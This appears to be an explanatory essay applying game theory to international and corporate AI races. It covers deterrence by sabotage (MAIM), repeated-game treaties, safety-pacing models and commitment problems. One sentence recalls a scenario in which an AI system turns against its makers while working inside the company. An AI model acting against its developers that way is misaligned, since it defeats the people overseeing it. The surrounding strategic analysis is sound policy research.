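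Subgame perfection is a weaker test when players have hidden information. Suppose A can race in two ways, B can't tell which one A has chosen, and striking is a mistake for B in both cases. B's two nodes form one information set, so no subgame begins at either of them. The only subgame is the whole tree, so subgame perfection no longer rules out B's empty threat to strike. The analyst then has to ask what B would do at that information set, given B's beliefs about which node it is at. Sequential equilibrium is one stricter standard that requires B's choice there to be optimal given those beliefs.

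Checking every alternative strategy takes a long time. A player with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 strategies. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the work to ten comparisons for that player. Under this principle, strategies are subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, at any of its decision nodes, by changing its action there and then following its original strategy.

To see why, suppose a player could gain by changing several actions. If the last change raises the player's payoff from that point on, it is a profitable single change. If it doesn't, the player can drop it without losing anything, leaving one fewer. Repeating this step must eventually reveal a profitable single change.

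The argument requires that players see all earlier moves (though several may move at once within a round) and that the list of changes is finite. In an endless game, the principle still holds if payoffs in the distant future count for less and less, but it can fail without that condition. Suppose a research programme is worth 1 to a government that funds it every year forever, and 0 otherwise. A government that plans never to fund it gains nothing by funding it for one year, but would gain by funding it every year.

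The analyst also has to check the nodes that the story never reaches. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 3 if it complies with a treaty, 2 if it builds a hidden data centre and leaves it idle, and 4 if it builds one and uses it. Its stated plan is never to build one and, if it somehow had one, to leave it idle. Building one and then leaving it idle lowers the payoff from 3 to 2, so no single change along the story's path benefits the country. But if the data centre existed, using it would raise the payoff from 2 to 4. Once the plan is corrected at that node, building the data centre raises the payoff from 3 to 4.

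### Making a threat credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a party can gain by limiting its own freedom. If B can no longer let A race unchallenged, A gets 2 for restraint and 0 for racing, so A shows restraint and B gets 3 instead of 1. In a scenario, B might set up an automatic cyberattack on A's training computers that begins if A exceeds an agreed limit. The story would have to show B setting this up before A decides, how A learns of it, and why B can't switch it off. A law requiring a strike is a weaker commitment because a parliament may be able to repeal it within days.

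B could also delegate the decision to someone with different preferences. A general who valued striking at 2 and letting the race pass at 1 would strike, even though the government wouldn't. A scenario that relies on delegation should specify which person or body decides and what they want, and establish that the government can't overrule them at the last moment.

Reputation matters because backing down now can lower B's payoffs in later disputes. Striking lowers B's payoff by 1 in this example, so B would strike if backing down would lower its future payoffs by more than 1. The scenario could show B carrying out smaller threats at a loss to itself, with other disputes still ahead. Later disputes are hard to include if the current one is over superintelligence, because the winner may never need to worry about B again. Delaney also notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China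 has followed many of its past "final warnings" with little action, so America might wrongly take the next one for a bluff.

Schelling's best-known idea is the threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose war is worth −10 to both countries, so B would never start one deliberately. But B can put its forces on alert, and if A then keeps racing, there is a chance q of accidental war. A gets 1 if it backs down after the alert, and 4 if it continues and avoids war. It should therefore back down when

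4(1 − q) − 10q < 1,

which means q has to be above about 21 percent. B can credibly threaten this risk even though it can't credibly threaten a war. However, the danger has to be outside B's control, because B would cancel the alert if A called its bluff. A scenario that says only "tensions rose" leaves this out. It needs to describe what might go wrong, such as a false radar warning, and why neither government could stop it in time.

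### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to AI races in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. The attacks could start covertly and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The treaty in *AI 2040* includes a related threat, mutually assured compute destruction.

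Delaney separates the proposal's forecast that states will behave this way from its recommendation that they should make the arrangement more stable. A game tree can test the forecast. In this game, the leader is the country that is ahead in AI, and the rival is the other country.

| Point in the tree | Who decides | What deterrence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advance or hold back | Leader | dsL > (1 − ds)P |
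| Detect the bid or miss it | Chance | Detection has probability d |
| Sabotage or let it pass | Rival | sH > k + rE |
| Retaliate or back down | Leader | Backing down is worth more to the leader than retaliating |

Here s is the chance that sabotage ends the bid. Compared with holding back, the leader gains P if the bid succeeds and loses L if sabotage ends it. The rival suffers harm H if the leader succeeds, gives up k to carry out the sabotage, and suffers harm E if there is retaliation. The rival thinks retaliation has probability r. If it knew the leader's payoffs, r would be 0 or 1.

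Backward induction starts with the leader's response to sabotage. Delaney treats America as the leader and China as the rival, and thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that America would back down. Americans would want to avoid a world war, and China might offer to slow its own development in return. But American hawks might see backing down as weakness, or America might keep developing AI in underground data centres.

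China's decision depends on that estimate. With r at 40 percent, and assumed values of 50 percent for s, 1 for k and 20 for E, sabotage is worthwhile only if H is above 18. American dominance would have to be almost as bad for China as American retaliation. If China were sure that America would back down, H would only need to be above 2.

Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it and, if so, a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying these by the 60 percent chance that America backs down gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. Delaney acknowledges that the last two steps affect each other, because China is less likely to sabotage American AI if it expects America to escalate. And if America expects both the sabotage and that it would back down,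 it may decide not to race, in which case there would be no sabotage.

If P and L are equal, the leader holds back at the first node when ds is above 50 percent. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. That would make L small. If L is a tenth of P, ds has to be above 91 percent, and even a 95 percent chance of detection combined with a 95 percent chance of success gives only about 90 percent.

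Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader carries on. It can steer the leader away from the riskiest methods and force it to divert money from research to defences. It would also give other states clear evidence of the leader's intentions. A game tree with a single yes-or-no choice can't represent these responses, so it needs options between advancing and holding back.

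### Detection, red lines and escalation

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, finds the proposal circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to tell when to carry out the threat. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from outside the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

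Poor detection matters in another way as well. A rival that can't see clearly may attack a leader that is holding back. If it does so with probability f, advancing is better for the leader when

(1 − ds)P > (d − f)sL.

Suppose P and L are equal, d is 80 percent and s is 90 percent. If there are no false alarms, the leader holds back. If f is 50 percent, the leader does slightly better by advancing, because holding back gives it too little protection. The threat therefore has to come with a believable assurance that the leader will be safe if it complies.

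Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They may be right about the danger, but it doesn't follow that the threat would work. They also point out that frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies are inclined to spy on them, which supports a high value of d.

Hendrycks proposes that the red line that triggers sabotage be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs carries out AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this could happen too quickly for a rival to respond. The leader might also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Suppose each of ten steps lowers the rival's payoff by 2, and each act of sabotage lowers it by 5. If sabotage undoes only the latest step, the rival never responds, although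 it loses 20 in total. If one attack would end the project for good, the rival should attack at the first step. Whether small steps defeat the threat therefore depends on how long the damage from sabotage lasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misjudges the line, a small early attack can correct the mistake. That works only if the first attack remains small, which depends on how the leader decides to retaliate, if at all.

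MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and even the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, America and China often sabotage each other covertly, but both keep making progress. A threat strong enough to deter might have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would make retaliation more likely.

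Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because deterrence slows both sides, but they worry that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending against every kind of sabotage would take a lot of time and money and put a project at a competitive disadvantage.

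Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, thinks the threat isn't credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A leading country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for ambiguous signs.

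Part of the disagreement is about the comparison with nuclear weapons. In the nuclear standoff, each side can retaliate after an attack, so waiting is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as the value V that a state would have to place on victory before a first strike was worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. If π is one half and I is 1, V is 12 when D is 10, and 102 when D is 100. Greater destruction therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AGI race, waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the corresponding threshold doesn't depend on D.

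Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks features of nuclear deterrence such as reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the rival sabotages the project before it succeeds instead of punishing the leader afterwards. They are right that the rival's inequality doesn't require the leader to know who attacked, and anonymity even helps the rival by lowering r. But the inequality does require the rival to be willing to risk retaliation, and the leader can use Schelling's methods too. If the leader makes retaliation automatic, r rises and the threat of sabotage may no longer be credible.

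Delaney's policy advice shows how the same measures can help or harm deterrence. People who want MAIM to work should favour data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because that security would make projects harder to observe and sabotage. People who would rather America raced should want hardened data centres and a credible promise of severe retaliation.

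Mazarr proposes instead that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience over slowing the race. If a country can withstand whatever a more advanced rival does, H falls and the country has less reason to attack. But neither approach would make the leader hold back, so a scenario that depends on a pause would need another reason for it.

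### Root's five models

Root's first model treats sabotage as an ordinary policy rather than a threat. In this prisoner's dilemma between America and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This sabotage can't deter anyone, because each country does it whether or not the other holds back.

The second model adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might follow a breakthrough in AGI. These could increase the incentive to sabotage, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 to each country, mutual sabotage is worth 2, and if only one country sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Now suppose a country that sabotages alone also has an even chance of getting a weapon worth 10 to it and −10 to its victim. Its average payoff rises to 9, and the victim's falls to −4. The gain from sabotaging a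 cooperative rival grows from 1 to 6, and so does the loss from being the only one to cooperate.

Root's third model repeats the game. Repetition often helps countries cooperate because each can punish the other later, but in Root's analysis it strengthens the incentives to compete. One possible reason is that a wonder weapon might let a country win outright this year, in which case its victim may have no chance to punish it next year.

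The fourth model allows pre-emptive strikes, which further increase the instability. By backward induction, if A expects B to strike when A is about to succeed, A may prefer to strike earlier, and B, anticipating this, has a reason to strike earlier still.

Cooperation is possible only in the last model. Root adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others, and finds they could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the MAIM tree, such dangers would lower the leader's prize, P. If P falls from 9L to L, the combined chance of detecting and stopping a bid needs to be only 50 percent instead of 90 percent. But as in the one-shot models, the danger gives a country a reason to hold back only if holding back reduces the danger.

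Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, a more hopeful conclusion than that of Root's first four models. If the game is a stag hunt, though, a treaty would still have to reassure both sides, and a threat of sabotage could undermine that reassurance.

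## Restraint sustained over time

A country can punish a broken treaty by going back to racing, without attacking anyone. If two countries face the same choice every year, one that cheats now may lose the benefit of its rival's restraint in every later year.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone and 2 from mutual racing. Suppose both countries plan to show restraint until either one races, and to race forever after that. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A country that cheats gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth the same to it as a steady yearly payoff of

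4(1 − δ) + 2δ.

This is less than 3 when δ is above one half, so a country that cares enough about the future keeps the treaty. The threat is also credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. δ can represent impatience, the chance that the game continues for another year, or a mix of the two.

The plan fails if both countries know which year will be the last. Both race in that year because neither has a future to protect. A breach in the previous year therefore brings no extra punishment, so both race in that year too, and the same argument applies to every earlier year. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this failure of repetition the Chainstore Paradox.

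### The folk theorem

Without a known last year, restraint is only one of many stable outcomes. This follows from the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* for players who value the future less than the present. If two such players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In this prisoner's dilemma, a country can guarantee itself 2 by always racing, so any feasible pair of averages both above 2 qualifies.

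Some of these equilibria look nothing like a working treaty. Suppose country A openly races every third year while B shows restraint throughout. A's average payoff is about 3.33 and B's is about 2.33. B puts up with this because the alternative is a permanent race, which would give it 2. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.83.

This is a problem for anyone checking a scenario, because if the players are patient enough, the only stories that fail the check are those that leave a player with less than it could have secured alone. A story passes whether both sides keep the treaty, A breaks it every third year, or both race from the start. Rasmusen (1992) describes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and adds that much depends on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium".

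Setting an end date doesn't reliably solve the problem. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a long but finite game can come close to any of the same payoffs if the players are slightly unsure of each other's preferences. For example, a small chance that the rival government is the kind that keeps its word can be enough to stop the unravelling.

An analyst can still compare scenarios by how patient the players must be. Mutual restraint needs a δ of 0.5 and the one-sided treaty needs 0.83, so the treaty requires more patient players, even though both scenarios can pass the test. The analyst can also restrict the strategies that players may use, or add features of an AI race that the textbook game lacks, the most important being that the race may end.

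### When AGI ends the game

Abraham and colleagues extended their one-shot race to many rounds. In each round, both countries choose between racing and restraint, and AGI does not arrive with probability p. If it does arrive, the game ends with the same payoffs as in the one-shot version. If it doesn't, the countries may collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress, then play another round.

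Suppose there are no interim returns, and A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1, as before. Each country then gets 6 from mutual restraint, 6.6 from racing alone and 5 from mutual racing, so restraint fails the one-shot test.

Now suppose that any breach leads to permanent racing by both sides. A country that breaks the agreement gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, for an average of

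6.6(1 − p) + 5p.

This is below 6 when p is above 0.375.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Keep to restraint | Race now, then both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 6.28 |
| 0.375 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.80 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.16 |

Cheating gains 0.6 if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, and loses 1 if it doesn't. When p is 0.5, these outcomes are equally likely and cheating loses 0.2 on average. When p is 0.2, the game will probably end before the punishment begins.

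A round here is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose AGI is three years away on average and has the same chance of arriving each month until it does. If the rival takes two years to respond, p is about 0.51 and restraint holds, but if it takes three, p is about 0.37 and restraint narrowly fails. A treaty scenario should therefore specify a response time as well as a date for AGI.

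The rival may also miss the breach. If it has a probability d of detecting secret racing in each round, and the cheat goes on racing until caught, restraint holds when

d ≥ 0.6(1 − p) ÷ p.

Inspectors need a 60 percent chance of catching cheating in each round when p is 0.5, but only 7 percent when p is 0.9, because they will probably have many rounds in which to find it. Abraham and colleagues argue more generally that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival isn't cooperating.

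False alarms weaken restraint too, because they can start a permanent race when nobody has cheated. With p at 0.5 and perfect detection of real breaches, the agreement survives as long as the chance of a false alarm is below 25 percent a round.

The threat is subgame perfect, since a country facing a racing rival gets 5 by racing and 3.4 by holding back. But after a breach, both countries would do better to forgive and return to restraint, which is worth 6 to each. If a country expects to be forgiven after one round, cheating is worth 6.3 when p is 0.5, so the agreement fails. If diplomats quickly repair a broken treaty in a scenario, its writer has to explain why no country broke the treaty sooner.

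In this model, mutual racing differs from mutual restraint only by the loss c, so the shared danger is the only punishment, and without it the threat to race would deter nobody. Restraint requires p > 1 − c/1.6, so if c is 0.2 rather than 1, p has to be above 0.875.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p might change as knowledge accumulates. An expected change could undermine the agreement well before it happens. Suppose both governments know that p will fall below 0.375 in 2031 and stay there. They will race from 2031 whatever happens before then, so a breach in 2030 can't bring any further punishment, and they race in 2030 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails immediately, just as it does with a known last year. A treaty can hold for a decade and break down shortly before AGI arrives only if the timing surprises somebody.

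Returns earned before AGI arrives can strengthen or weaken the agreement. If restraint earns more than racing in those years, a long wait makes the agreement stronger. But if a racing country earns 0.1 more than a restrained one in each round without AGI, perhaps because it has better products to sell, the same threat sustains restraint only when p is between about 0.42 and 0.89. Below that range, AGI is likely to arrive before the punishment, and above it, AGI is more than nine rounds away on average, so the small gains from racing have time to add up.

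### A race against safety research

In the RAND model, only the arrival of AGI ends the game, and a country that has raced for a year has no more capability than one that hasn't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model in which progress accumulates and a disaster can end the game at any time. They asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to America and China.

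Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so slowing down never erases a lead by itself. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, stays level or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold.

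Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. Racing means moving at speed 1. Restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", means keeping level with the safety threshold by moving at speed g.

They look mainly for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state (the two capabilities and the safety threshold) and no firm can gain by deviating in any state. A firm can respond to a rival's lead but not to how the rival got it. This excludes the grim trigger and many of the odder equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

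In the restraint equilibrium, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold move forward together at speed g. If one falls behind, it races to catch up. The leader may wait for it, but if safety is too far behind, the leader races on and accepts the danger.

Which equilibria exist depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a permanent race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides effective hazards into three regions.

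| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent restraint is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Restraint is an equilibrium, permanent racing is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both hold back. With these numbers, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both move at the speed of safety. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, which is worth the danger to both firms if the hazard is below 0.5.

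The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader races, so the leader considers only the growth from its own capability. Racing at speed 1 instead of 0.5 adds 1 to that growth rate. If the hazard is above 1, even a short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the progress it gives up.

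Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is level with the safety threshold and leads the other by 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both then race. For each unit of the leader's initial profit, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

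If the rival stops racing once it has caught up, both firms continue safely. That continuation is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, which raises the value of the same slowdown to about 0.370, so the leader should slow down. If the leader can see what the rival does when it catches up and respond at once, a 17 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make the slowdown worthwhile. A scenario in which the leading company slows down first can therefore be reasonable in this region, but it has to include what the second company plans to do when it catches up.

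Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, since patient firms care more about future danger. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, the racing equilibrium persists for some levels of risk even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

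If the firms remember past breaches, permanent racing is a credible punishment over a range of hazards, but it sustains permanent restraint only where mutual restraint is worth at least as much as mutual racing. This is the same lower cutoff as before, because a firm can always secure the value of a mutual race by racing, and no threat can push it below that.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a level start at the threshold is a permanent race. (With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate plus the effective hazard must exceed 5.) Under those conditions, a scenario with lasting restraint would fail the check, no matter what threats it includes. The folk theorem allows many outcomes because it assumes that players are patient and face the same game every year, and neither has to be true here.

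Some of the multiple equilibria return at lower discount rates. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two firms take turns at risky development, one waiting while the other proceeds. Both earn more than they would by staying at the safety threshold, so a stable arrangement between companies isn't necessarily safe.

The model makes restraint look simpler than it would be. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, and staying at it carries no risk. They also can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. On the other hand, the firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

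### Hidden progress and hidden restraint

So far, each firm could see the other's capability at all times. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time, L, before deployment. Until then, the rival firm can't see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger.

The firms agree to restraint and plan to race if they see a breach. A firm that cheats immediately has L units of time before its rival notices. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if both firms race from that point on. The longest lag at which the firms can sustain restraint, L*, is the lag at which cheating and restraint are equally valuable.

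Fudenberg and Koh give the equation but no numerical example. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, it produces these results:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9, restraint is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth about 0.345 with almost no lag and matches the value of restraint at a lag of 0.61. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would rather stay at the safety threshold even if its rival never found out about cheating. Mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that slows down while its rival races only falls behind.

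To compare L* with the dates in a scenario, an analyst has to convert the model's units into years. If a discount rate of 3 stands for 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years and a lag of 0.61 is about six years. On the same scale, the profits of two racing firms would grow by about 10 percent a year, which is slow for an AI boom. The model can't represent an industry whose profits keep growing faster than firms discount the future, because the value of a race without disasters would be infinite.

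The assumption that undeployed models are harmless also matters. In *AI 2027*, the system that turns against its makers does so while working inside the company. If undeployed models were dangerous, a party that cheated would face that danger during the lag and so gain less by cheating, but its rival would be in danger before seeing any sign of a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. This would shorten the lag, so restraint would survive under a wider range of conditions.

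A delay in seeing what rivals do can hide restraint as well as a breach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If every stop is visible immediately, no equilibrium continues the race past the point where the danger of going on outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

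If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first firm to stop falls behind while the other continues and the danger remains. When detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A treaty scenario therefore needs inspection that can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped, as well as catch it cheating.

Faster detection can also backfire when firms have moderate trust in each other. In one version, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped immediately may prefer to go second. This can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though that equilibrium returns if detection becomes faster still.

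### When the catastrophe cancels out

In both the RAND model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. But in the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that introduced the "suicide region", the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when countries deploy AGI.

The paper compares the country that deploys AGI first, the leader, with the one that doesn't, the follower. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it works safely, D the harm to each country if it doesn't, and I the leader's cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

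Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 20. A country would rather lead than follow once V is above 1.25, but it expects a gain only once V is above 6.25. If D rises to 200, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to 51.25, so the greater danger enlarges the suicide region between them without making any country more cautious.

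The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Including it with a value of 0 changes the result. Suppose V is 4, which is inside the suicide region, and each country has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| Country A's payoff | D = 20 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Only A deploys | −1.8 | −37.8 |
| Both try to deploy | −2.9 | −38.9 |
| Only B deploys | −4 | −40 |

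Leading is better than following by 2.2 in both columns, which is the paper's cancellation. But if B holds back, A is choosing between the top two rows, where the harm doesn't cancel because it occurs only if A deploys, so A should hold back too. The game is a stag hunt, and greater danger now favours restraint. A should hold back if it is at least 38 percent sure that B will when D is 20, or at least 3 percent sure when D is 200.

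The RAND model contains both comparisons, since the loss c cancels only when the rival is already racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier. A leader can reduce the danger until its rival catches up, and two firms can avoid it altogether if both hold back.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the other side can still influence a rival's decision to race. The paper itself draws this distinction. It reads the RAND model as describing the period before a race begins, whereas in its own game the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". That assumption is reasonable if a scenario includes a third country or company that nobody can stop. It is much harder to defend in a scenario about two governments that are negotiating,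 because it rules out an agreement from the start.

More competitors make the paper's assumption more plausible, since every one of them must hold back for nobody to deploy. They can also make each competitor more reckless. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

The suicide region paper allows an exception for verification. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the fear of coming second and wait until deployment is worth the risk. However, the paper expects this restraint to end when AGI is close, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Better monitoring would then sustain the agreement for years but trigger a race to deploy at the end. As in the RAND model, if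 both sides foresee that race, they have less reason to hold back beforehand.

The harm also stops cancelling if each country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, which gives each a further reason to deploy first. Suppose a country puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. With D at 20, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 2, which is more than the deployment cost of 1. The country would therefore rather lead than follow even if AGI had no economic value. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this incentive becomes.

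The paper proposes two remedies that reduce the leader's payoff relative to the follower's. The first requires a country or company to deposit money before deployment, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to come first because nobody could collect a fine after an existential catastrophe. It would have to be twice D to delay deployment until deploying benefits the two countries together. The paper concedes that no one could pay this much for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

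The second remedy is to share the prize. With π at 0.8, I at 1 and D at 20, the suicide region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 44 percent of the value of a safe AGI. Coming second is then less bad, so neither country has to trust the other to hold back. But the follower has to trust the leader to hand over the promised share after AGI has made the leader more powerful.

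## Promises that a stronger actor may later break

A leader's promise to share the value of AGI can run into a commitment problem, in which a deal would help both sides but fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Political scientists worked out this logic while studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is destructive and both sides would do better to agree on the likely result beforehand. One of his explanations is that a state may fight now because it can't trust its rival to keep any deal after a coming shift in power.

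### Why a good deal can fail

Suppose two states will divide a prize worth 1 next year. If they fight a war, each loses 0.1 and the winner takes the whole prize. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but by next year one state's chance will have fallen to 10%. The rising state promises the declining one 0.45 of the prize.

| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
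| The rising state keeps its promise | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| War after the shift | 0 | 0.8 |

Both states prefer the promised division to war now. But after the shift, the rising state would get 0.8 by fighting and only 0.55 by keeping its promise, so it won't keep it. It probably won't have to fight, because the declining state would get nothing from a war and can do no better than accept whatever the rising state offers. The declining state expects this, so it attacks now and gets 0.4.

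This is a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Neither state has misjudged the other, since both know every number in the table.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which no promise can prevent the war. The rising state can't credibly offer more than what is left after it takes what it could win by fighting, which here is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. In this example, peace is impossible if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than the two war costs combined, and it falls by 0.4 while the costs total 0.2. If the chance fell only to 0.35, the rising state would no longer gain by fighting instead of keeping the promise, although it might still push for better terms. Higher war costs also make peace easier, which matters if both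 states have nuclear weapons.

The result changes if the rising state can hand over part of the prize immediately. Suppose it gives the declining state 0.45 and can't take it back. The declining state now has more than the 0.4 it would get from war, whatever happens next year. If only 0.3 of the prize exists today, the rising state can hand that over and promise another 0.15, but the declining state will ignore the promise and attack because 0.3 is less than 0.4.

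The transfer also has to come just as the declining state's chance to attack is passing. If the state has already used up its 0.45 and can still fight on even terms, it would get 0.625 by attacking for the rest.

Fearon's own model spreads the prize over many periods, and the rising state can give up everything it would receive in the first. If p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning in the first period, p₂ its chance in every later one, c the declining state's war cost and δ the weight on the next period, war is unavoidable when

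δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

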